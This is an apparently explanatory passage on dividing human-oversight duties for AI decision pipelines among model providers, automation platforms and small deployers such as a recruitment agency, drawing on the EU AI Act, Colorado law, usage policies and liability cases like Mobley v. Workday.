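Even if the web shop's owner leaves her log unread for months, her pipeline sends every customer's message through the servers of a large AI company, the model provider. The provider has far more staff and technical skill than she does. It sees most of the text the pipeline handles but very little of what happens afterwards. Its terms usually require businesses that use its model to have people review serious decisions, but neither the EU's AI Act nor Colorado's law requires the provider to check that they do.

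### One application on the provider's servers

Suppose a nurse applies to the recruitment agency. The pipeline first sends the model provider a photograph of her CV, and the model returns the text. The second request contains that text, and the model returns a list of facts that omits her nursing registration. The third contains the list and the job advertisement, and the model returns a score of 31. The agency's own software compares the score with the cut-off and sends a rejection letter. The provider sees neither of these last two steps because they don't call the model. If the model also drafts the letter, the provider sees the draft but not whether the agency sent it.

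| The model provider can see | It can't see |
|---|---|
| The CV, the instructions and the job advertisement | The cut-off, which is in the agency's software |
| The extracted facts and the score of 31 | Whether a recruiter opened the CV before the letter left |
| About 1,200 requests a week, three for each application, and when they arrived | Which applicants received a rejection |
| The account holder, the payment details and the secret key used | Who lost a job, who complained and what the agency replied |

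The provider briefly holds both the nurse's CV, which includes a registration, and the output list, which omits it. But somebody would have to compare the two to notice the omission, and requests don't usually carry a label linking them to one applicant. The timing of requests is only weak evidence of whether anyone is watching. Steady traffic at three in the morning suggests an empty office, but the agency may be holding the results until a recruiter arrives.

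The agency also lacks some relevant information. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, but the firms further down the chain better understand how they use the system. For example, the provider may know that its model reads two-column pages badly, while the agency knows that half its nurses send two-column CVs.

### Several vendors and short memories

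When a business uses models from several providers, each provider sees less of the pipeline. If the agency uses one company's model to extract facts from CVs and another's to score them, the first company sees the nurse's registration, but the second receives a list that omits it. Neither sees both the full CV and the low score. Using different companies can reduce shared errors, but it also makes each company less able to notice an error.

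In some arrangements, the model provider can't see which business is using its model or how. The web shop's owner bought her pipeline from a software firm, which may serve thousands of shops through one account, so the model provider may know only the software firm. Amazon states that companies whose models it offers through its Bedrock cloud service can't see customers' prompts. If a firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computer, the model's maker can't see any of that use.

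Automation platforms may have the best view of human oversight. Services such as Zapier, Make and n8n let a firm connect AI models to email and payment accounts with little programming. A platform that runs the whole pipeline on its own servers can record whether there is an approval step, how long someone took to click and whether the letter was sent, but not whether that person read the CV.

Providers also delete what they see. According to their 2025 documentation, OpenAI kept API requests for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and Google kept Gemini API requests for 55 days. Some business customers can arrange for a provider not to retain their requests. The provider can still run automatic checks as a request passes through, but it can't review the request later. Even under the ordinary terms, if a nurse complains after ten weeks, probably only the agency could still have her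 records. The AI Act's six-month rule for logs will give the agency a reason to keep them.

Small firms also struggle to see what their suppliers do. According to Crenshaw, Colorado's October draft rules required a deployer to name the sources of the personal data behind a decision, and presumed the deployer knew which sources its vendors used. Crenshaw called this infeasible for deployers with complex vendor relationships and asked the state to drop the presumption. The agency can name its source, since the applicant sent the CV. But a firm whose screening product adds data from elsewhere would have to rely on what the vendor tells it.

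### What the usage policies require

A usage policy is the part of a provider's contract that lists what customers may not do. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all include rules on serious decisions about people. The versions compared here took effect between December 2024 and October 2025, but providers revise them often, so a firm should check the current wording.

| Policy | Rule on human review | Is reading 20 of 300 rejections enough? |
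|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review" | Probably not |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | A qualified professional must review the content or decision before it is final | No |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas "without human supervision" | Arguably |

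All three policies cover employment, so a pipeline that rejects applicants without any human involvement breaches each of them. The policies require different kinds of oversight. Google's "supervision" is the loosest term. A recruiter who reads a random sample, monitors the rejection rate and can stop rejection letters from going out is arguably supervising the pipeline. Anthropic requires a review of each decision, which would take the agency 30 hours a week for 300 rejections. It also requires the customer to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI output.

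The contract can therefore be stricter than the law. UK law lets the agency reject applicants automatically if it provides safeguards, and the AI Act probably doesn't require a person to review every recruitment decision. An agency that complies with both could still lose its account for breaching the contract.

These policies bind the provider's customers, who normally have to make sure that their own users comply. The rejected nurse is not a party to the contract and probably can't enforce it. Anthropic said in August 2025 that its high-risk requirements apply when output reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The agency's rejection letter goes to an individual, so the requirements apply, but an agency that only sold scores to employers might argue that they don't. The requirements are less of a concern for the web shop, since a dispute over an £80 refund is unlikely to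 count as a high-stakes decision.

### Monitoring for misuse

Providers monitor their customers, mainly for misuse such as writing malware or running scams. Software scans requests for signs of it, and staff can investigate suspicious accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on accounts they banned for cybercrime, fraud and covert influence campaigns.

Providers can enforce their rules against an ordinary developer most easily when the use is public. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a company that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Anyone could visit the bot and see what it was for. There seems to be no comparable public case of a provider closing an account because a firm rejected job applicants without human review. Providers may have acted privately, since they seldom discuss individual business customers, but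 a small firm has little visible reason to expect a check.

An AI provider can recognise the danger in a request for malware from its text, but it cannot tell from a recruitment agency's request to score a CV whether a recruiter will read the result. To judge the decision, the provider would need the original CV, the final outcome and the standard the agency meant to apply. It would also have to read applicants' personal data for its own purposes, whereas it normally processes that data on the agency's instructions.

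A provider could more easily detect the type of use. Software that recognises a scam could also recognise an account that scores hundreds of CVs a week, and the provider could then ask who reviews them. OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications. It dropped this requirement in November 2022 and said it would rely on a mix of automated and manual monitoring for policy violations.

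The EU's rules for the most capable models add monitoring duties, but these are aimed at large-scale risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe in detail. The code calls for monitoring after release, using evidence such as user feedback and incident reports. Providers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A fault in one agency's pipeline would not qualify, though a bias that affected applicants at thousands of employers conceivably might.

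### Duties to help under the AI Act

The AI Act requires model providers to inform and assist the firms that build on their models, but not to supervise them. Article 53(1)(b), which has applied since August 2025, requires a provider to give those firms documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the formats it accepts, instructions for integrating it and the kinds of data used in training, but not how often it makes mistakes on a task such as reading CVs.

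The agency can ask providers for further necessary information. Those that signed the code's transparency chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to answer such requests, normally within 14 days, though providers can still withhold trade secrets. The agency could usefully ask what the provider knows about errors in extracting facts from scanned documents.

Article 25(4) could help the agency more. As amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model or tool for that system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agency is the system provider here, so its model supplier must make such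 an agreement with it once the duties for recruitment systems begin in December 2027.

A three-person firm cannot realistically negotiate its own agreement with an AI supplier. It will probably get the standard terms that everyone accepts when opening an account, which may barely cover recruitment. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary model terms, which would help small buyers most. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets no specific fine for a supplier that fails to make the agreement.

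Article 25(2) applies when somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one and becomes its new provider. The original provider must then cooperate closely with the new one. Where relevant to compliance, it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. The agency would benefit from this help, but Article 25(2) probably doesn't apply to it because it built its own system around a model.

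Even where Article 25(2) applies, the original provider has no duties under it if the provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The amended text has no rule on how clear the statement must be or where it must appear. An authority might apply the test in the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, under which a disclaimer alone is not always enough, but those guidelines don't settle the question.

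A policy that allows recruitment decisions with human review probably doesn't meet the condition of ruling out high-risk uses, because scoring applicants is still high-risk when a person reviews the scores. To avoid the duties in Article 25(2), the provider would have to forbid applicant scoring altogether.

Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. As worded, it requires a supplier to make the agreement even if the supplier's terms forbid high-risk uses. In practice, a supplier with such a ban would probably refuse to supply the agency at all if asked for the agreement.

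### Duties and exclusions in Colorado

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires a developer to give each deployer a set of documents that the law firm Alston & Bird compares to a "model card", a short standard description of an AI model. From January 2027 the documents must cover:

- intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones
- categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations, and circumstances in which nobody should use the tool
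- instructions for use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review
- information the deployer needs for its notices to consumers

The developer must also tell deployers within a reasonable time about material updates, including changes to the model or its default settings that are likely to affect its output. A small firm would then know when to restart its sampling.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026), good instructions should explain how to monitor the tool, where appropriate by reviewing both aggregate data and individual outputs, and how to find the main factors behind an output. A developer could withhold trade secrets, but it had to give its legal authority and still provide enough information to satisfy the law. If the web shop bought a product sold for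 deciding who may pay in instalments, its owner could expect all of this from the seller.

The agency probably can't require these disclosures from its model provider. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, developers owe them only for uses in which the tool was "marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold, or licensed" to materially influence such decisions. A provider that sells general access to its API and never mentions hiring can argue that it did none of these things. That argument is much weaker if its website offers a ready-made template for screening CVs.

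The law also excludes some companies from the definition of a developer, including a company whose component ends up in a decision-making system without its "actual knowledge". This seems to give providers a reason not to find out what their customers do. A provider that noticed the agency's CVs could lose this exclusion, but its knowledge alone would not oblige it to supply instructions, because the limit on marketing and contracts would still apply.

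The August draft put a separate duty on firms in the middle of the chain, which build a covered product on other companies' models and sell it to customers who configure it further. These firms had to obtain the upstream developers' documents, within reason, and pass them on. In the draft's example, a firm that builds an application on third-party language models had to obtain the documents "to the extent possible". If the model provider falls outside the law, there may be no documents to pass on.

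### When the terms forbid the use

Colorado's law also excludes technology that communicates with consumers to inform them, answer questions or generate other content, if it meets two conditions. It must not be contracted, marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy must forbid using its output in them. This exclusion fits a chat assistant better than an API that returns scores to a program. A policy that allows such decisions with human review may not meet the second condition, because it doesn't forbid them.

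The first condition is a problem for chatbot makers, because a customer could break it by configuring the tool to judge applicants. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked the state in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) to clarify that a developer doesn't lose its exclusion because of a customer's independent choice. It also asked that a general prohibition in the terms be enough, without active monitoring. There is a practical case for this, since a company with millions of users can't know what each of them does with an answer. But a provider could then meet the second condition with one sentence in its terms, without ever checking whether anyone obeys it.

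Suppose a provider's terms forbid any use in hiring, its marketing avoids the subject, and the agency uses the provider's chat assistant to reject applicants anyway. The consequences fall almost entirely on the agency:

| | The provider | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Owes no cooperation under Article 25(2) if its ban is clear enough | Becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow |
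| Colorado | Probably owes no instructions for monitoring or human review | Must still notify applicants, explain rejections and offer review where commercially reasonable |
| Contract | May close the account | Is in breach, and reveals this if it asks for help |

Under Colorado's law, the agency must supply some details on request, such as the tool's version and the types of data used, only to the extent that the developer provides the necessary information. Even when that information is missing, the agency must still have a competent person reconsider the nurse's application.

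Both laws thus protect a provider better if it bans a use outright than if it allows the use with human review. The law firm Goodwin expects the Colorado law to encourage developers to define intended uses clearly in their contracts, because this reduces their exposure to discrimination claims (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*). Clear limits can also help small buyers, because an owner who reads "not for hiring" before paying can choose a product whose seller supports hiring and supplies instructions for it. A ban does the most harm when the owner finds it after building the pipeline, or when every affordable supplier has the same ban.

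### Oversight tools that suppliers could offer

Suppliers could make oversight cheaper without judging any decisions themselves, and many of the tools they would need already exist. Amazon's Augmented AI, announced in 2019, can send low-confidence results, or a random percentage of all results, to human reviewers. Google withdrew the review queue for its document-reading service in January 2025. Since 2025, OpenAI's and Google's toolkits for building agents have let developers require approval for an action, such as sending an email. Zapier and n8n offer approval steps that owners can add without programming.

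| Tool | What it could do for the agency | What suppliers have offered |
|---|---|---|
| Review queue | Collect doubtful rejections for a recruiter | Augmented AI; approval steps in Zapier and n8n |
| Default hold | Keep letters back until somebody approves them | Approval settings that the developer has to switch on |
| Logs | Show the CV, the extracted facts and the score together | Records of model requests, usually without the final decision |
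| Sampling | Pick random rejections and hide the score from the reviewer | Random selection in Augmented AI; tools that test a model on stored cases |
| Check on declared use | Ask what the account is for and who reviews the results | A form on Bedrock for first-time users of Anthropic's models |

The agency would still have to assemble these parts into a weekly routine itself. A supplier could build the routine once, including the planted faults that test the reviewer, and provide it to thousands of small customers.

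Default settings matter most for firms with no technical staff. In OpenAI's and Google's toolkits, actions run without approval unless the developer requires it. n8n's approval step can have a time limit, after which the pipeline continues even if nobody has responded. The owner must then make sure that the next step holds the letter if there was no response.

A model provider can't impose this hold alone, because the agency sends the letter from its own email account. The provider can decline to return a score, or return one with a warning that a person should review it, but the agency's software can ignore the warning. Whoever runs the last step is better placed to impose the hold. For example, an automation platform could hold every message that follows an AI score on a job application until the owner chose another setting.

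Checks on declared uses have a similar limit. The question "Does a person review each decision?" on a form would alert an owner who had never considered it, but she could tick "yes" and change nothing. The model provider has no record to compare with her answer. The platform might have one, such as a log of 300 approvals that took five seconds each.

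## Who should carry the duty of oversight

The laws described so far leave most oversight to the business that runs the pipeline, even if it has three employees and its suppliers have thousands. Oversight consists of finding faults, correcting them, and compensating the people they harm, and different parties could take on each of these tasks.

Who should carry the duty of oversight depends on the kind of fault. A model that loses nursing registrations from two-column CVs has a design fault. An agency that screens junior applicants with a cut-off meant for senior posts is misusing a sound tool. An agency whose job advertisement lists a licence the job doesn't require has given its pipeline bad local data.

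### The case for moving duties to providers

A very small firm has few reviewers. Reading every rejected CV would take the agency 30 hours a week, while reading a sample takes only seven. This shortage matters most for design faults, because a recruiter may need weeks to notice one and can't correct somebody else's model. It matters less for misuse, since checking a cut-off takes minutes. A provider's larger workforce wouldn't help with bad local data, because nobody there knows which licences the agency's client requires.

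Providers may also be able to prevent some errors more cheaply than their customers can. Suppose 2,000 recruitment firms use a model that loses registrations. If the provider spends €60,000 on finding and correcting the fault, that is €30 per firm. If each firm instead spends ten hours looking for it, at €30 an hour, the total is €600,000, and some firms will still miss it. Customers can prevent misuse and bad data more cheaply, because they already know their own vacancies, while the provider would have to study every customer's.

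The AI Act makes deployers monitor high-risk systems on the assumption that they know more than providers about a system in use and have more control over it. In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) think providers are sometimes better placed to do this. Their study draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study.

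Another argument concerns firms that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Bauer cites work by Summers (1983) and Shavell (1986) showing that such a firm's liability is in practice limited to its assets. Suppose a check costing €5,000 a year would cut the chance of €200,000 in claims from 5% to 1%. The check is worth doing because it prevents €8,000 of expected harm. But an agency with assets of €30,000 would save only €1,200 in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to do the check. The same problem arises with all three kinds of fault. This is a reason for someone with more money to cover the agency's liability, but an insurer could do that as easily as a provider.

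Finally, one measure by a provider can reach thousands of deployers. A corrected model helps every agency that uses it, and a default setting that holds rejection letters could limit misuse by owners who never open the settings page. Neither measure would correct a wrong advertisement. A provider's mistakes can spread just as widely, since a faulty update can affect every customer on the same day.

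### The case for leaving them with deployers

The argument for provider duties is therefore strongest for design faults. One argument against them is that the deployer decides what the pipeline is for. A representative of the forklift maker Jungheinrich told Hacker and colleagues that a provider can't give deployers all the information they need, because it doesn't know what they will use the system for. The agency also knows things that the model is never given, for example that one client accepts nurses whose registration is pending. The agency also takes the profit, so if the pipeline saves 40 hours of reading a week, it seems fair to ask the agency to use some of them for checking. These arguments are weaker when a firm buys a finished product, because the seller then chose the purpose too.

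Oversight by providers could also reduce applicants' privacy, because a model provider's staff would have to read their CVs and might have to keep them for longer than they do now. But this objection applies only to duties that involve monitoring customers. A provider can test a model before release, publish its known faults and choose safe default settings without looking at any customer's data.

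Providers might respond to new duties by dropping small customers. If the agency pays €600 a year for its model and the provider expects €1,000 a year in claims over the agency's rejections, the provider will raise its price or change its terms to forbid using the model for recruitment. Unlike a large employer, the agency couldn't negotiate an exception. Still, the €1,000 cost already exists, and without provider liability, rejected applicants bear whatever part of it the agency doesn't pay.

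Deployers may take less care if somebody else is liable, and some already rely heavily on their suppliers. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025). Ten spoke of having to put "blind faith" in third parties' compliance, and three saw the AI provider or product developer as the accountable party. Only one interviewee worked at a firm with 50 staff or fewer, and the interviews don't show that anybody checked less as a result. The law can reduce the problem by dividing damages according to fault, so that a careless deployer still pays its share.

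### The cheapest cost avoider

The standard test for such disputes in law and economics comes from Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. It can do this by placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

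If bargaining were easy, who the law held liable would matter less, because the agency could pay its provider to correct the model. In practice, the agency accepts standard terms, and the rejected nurse has no contract with the provider.

| Fault | Cheapest cost avoider: recruitment agency | Cheapest cost avoider: web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The model loses registrations: the model provider | The product pays a refund twice after a restart: the software firm |
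| Misuse | The cut-off is too high for junior posts: the agency | The owner uses a refund tool to decide who may pay in instalments: the owner, though the software firm might block this cheaply |
| Bad local data | The advertisement lists the wrong licence: the agency | The order list is three days old, so genuine orders look invented: the owner |

Some design faults come from the agency, because it built the pipeline. If its software scores the extracted record without comparing it to the CV, no model provider can fix that.

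The cheapest remedy often needs both parties. An agency that knows its model loses registrations can spend an hour writing a rule that holds the affected CVs. But somebody has to tell the agency about the fault first, and the provider can tell 2,000 firms with one email. Calabresi's test therefore supports a duty on the provider to test and warn, and a duty on the agency to act on the warning.

The test depends on total cost, regardless of who is harmed. A precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents therefore fails, even if the same few foreign-trained nurses are harmed every time.

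### Who is liable now

If a business's own chatbot misleads a customer, the business will probably have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page on the site said otherwise, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the web shop's owner should expect a similar outcome if her pipeline promises a refund that her policy excludes.

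*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the person harmed can sue the supplier instead of the business that used its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. As Chang explains in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), US employment discrimination law also covers "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue claims based on the software's unequal effects. She read the software as taking part in decisions, "not simply implementing in a rote way" what employers had asked for. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), she ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

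No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In June 2026 she kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there, according to *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (Law360). On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer switches on and configures the features. The class-action hearing is set for March 2027, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

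Chang argues that customers' control over Workday's software makes the company more like an agent, because an agent acts for someone else and under their control. Employers that use the software can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override decisions. If Chang is right, a deployer's power to oversee a product helps make its vendor liable. Chang would exempt vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring.

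The recruitment agency's model provider falls between the two. It returns a score, but it probably looks more like a supplier of tools, because it acts on the agency's instructions and has no say over the cut-off. The agency looks more like Workday, because its clients have delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it.

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product or component is liable even without fault. Bauer notes that the directive also provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

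But the directive compensates only for death or injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It would help a customer injured after the shop's chatbot advised mixing two cleaning products. It won't help a nurse who lost a job or a customer who lost £80, because it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. In February 2025, the Commission dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made other claims easier to prove. The nurse would have to rely on discrimination law or the GDPR, which lets her claim compensation from the agency for damage caused by a breach.

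Colorado's law addresses shared blame most directly. For decisions from January 2027, it divides liability for unlawful discrimination between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. If an applicant wins $50,000 over a screening product that an agency bought, and the court finds the agency 70% at fault and the developer 30%, the agency owes $35,000 and the developer $15,000. Unless existing law makes each of them liable for the whole amount, the applicant can't collect the agency's unpaid share from the developer, and so may not recover the full award if the agency has few assets.

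The law also voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination, though both may buy insurance. Goodwin expects this to encourage developers and deployers to test their systems. However, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed, contracted for or otherwise supported. For other uses, a developer that supplied the required documents may keep a contract term that makes the deployer cover its costs. The company that provides the model for the agency's self-built pipeline is probably not a developer under this law, so the agency would bear the whole liability. The agency also can't defend itself by blaming the software.

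### Six ways to divide the work

The duty of oversight could be split between the agency and its suppliers in several ways. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which the pipeline has produced 45 rejections over the weekend and the agency opens at nine on Monday.

| Arrangement | Who does what on Monday morning |
|---|---|
| Duties follow control | A recruiter checks the cut-off and the advertisements and reads five of the rejections. The model provider's staff investigate a fault she reported on Friday. |
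| The automation platform is responsible | The platform has held all 45 letters and picked five at random, with the scores hidden. A recruiter reads the five and releases the rest. |
| Shared reviewer | A reviewer who works for five agencies reads the sample and withdraws one rejection. The recruiters interview candidates. |
| Insurance conditions | A recruiter reads the sample and saves a record that the insurer will inspect before renewal. |
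| Simplified duties | A recruiter reads the sample and fills in a one-page official form. |
| Ban on unattended rejections | The recruiters read all 45 CVs before any letter leaves, which takes four and a half hours of work. |

Assigning duties according to control is the best starting point because it comes closest to Calabresi's test. Hacker and colleagues find this principle already in European tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, which requires everyone in the chain to take the precautions that are possible and reasonable given their control. In 2013, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

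They would therefore delete the AI Act's monitoring duty for deployers where tort law already imposes one. That seems unwise for recruitment because, as they acknowledge, tort law has no public enforcement body. It depends on people knowing they have been wronged, and the nurse who received the courteous rejection letter doesn't know that.

Hacker and colleagues' proposals for model providers are more useful. Providers would have to give firms that build high-risk systems details of known failures and reasonable access for testing, and authorities could fine those that refused. A provider could avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses, as it can under the present Article 25(2). They also suggest a store where providers could voluntarily deposit their original models. If a modified model caused harm, the firm that adapted it could run the same case on the original to see whether the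 fault was already there. If the provider had deposited nothing, courts would presume it was at fault unless it could show otherwise. A similar store would help the agency prove that a model lost the nurse's registration, even after the provider had retired that version.

Dividing duties creates what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem", in which control, knowledge and responsibility are spread over so many parties that nobody sees the whole risk or answers for it. A deployer can have a duty to manage risks but lack the technical means to monitor or override an agent. The makers of the tools that AI agents use often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, so its main duties don't apply to them. As a first step, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information already collected under the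 Act. That could reveal a fault common to many firms, but the office had only about 125 staff in late 2025 and couldn't follow up on individual agencies.

Making automation platforms responsible would close part of this gap. The law could require a platform that runs the last step to hold serious decisions by default, draw random samples and keep the log. The platform shouldn't have to judge the CVs, because it knows no more about nursing than the model provider does. These rules wouldn't cover an agency that ran its own program.

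A shared reviewer would relieve the shortage of staff. Five agencies that each need seven hours of review a week could keep one person busy full-time. If all five use the same model and each contributes 20 random cases a week, a fault that affects 1% of decisions at every agency has a 63% chance of appearing in the combined sample, compared with 18% in a single agency's sample. Colorado's law requires the deployer to designate the reviewer but doesn't require her to be an employee. The contract would have to let her withdraw a rejection herself to give her the authority the law requires. She may hesitate to do so if the agencies can easily replace her, so a trade association would be a better employer.

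An insurer could compensate victims when a firm can't, and could require regular sampling as a condition of cover. That condition improves oversight only if the insurer checks that the firm complies. Bauer argues that even a large policy is no evidence that a firm can oversee its AI if the insurer doesn't monitor the firm. Cover may also be harder to find, because exclusions for generative AI appeared in January 2026. A small firm should ask whether its existing policy still covers its pipeline.

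Hacker and colleagues reject a general exemption for small firms, because a badly designed hiring system discriminates just as much when its provider has fewer than 250 employees. They would keep the requirements but make them cheaper to meet through free consultations with regulators, templates for common uses such as recruitment, shared testing tools, and vouchers for assessments and training. These measures would reduce the agency's legal fees and paperwork, but not the time it needs to read CVs.

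Legislators have already banned full automation of some decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Since 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether a health insurer may deny coverage for treatment as medically unnecessary.

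A ban on decisions without human review gives every affected person a reviewer, at least on paper, and makes the firm that benefits from the decision pay for the review. But an overstretched firm may be tempted to approve cases without reading them, which, as Green warned, can make a flawed system look safe. The case for a ban is strongest where a mistake does grave and irreversible harm, as with some refusals of medical treatment. A three-person recruitment agency can still withdraw most mistaken rejections if it finds them within a few days. Holding each batch until a recruiter has read a sample protects each applicant less than a full review would, but three people can do the work.
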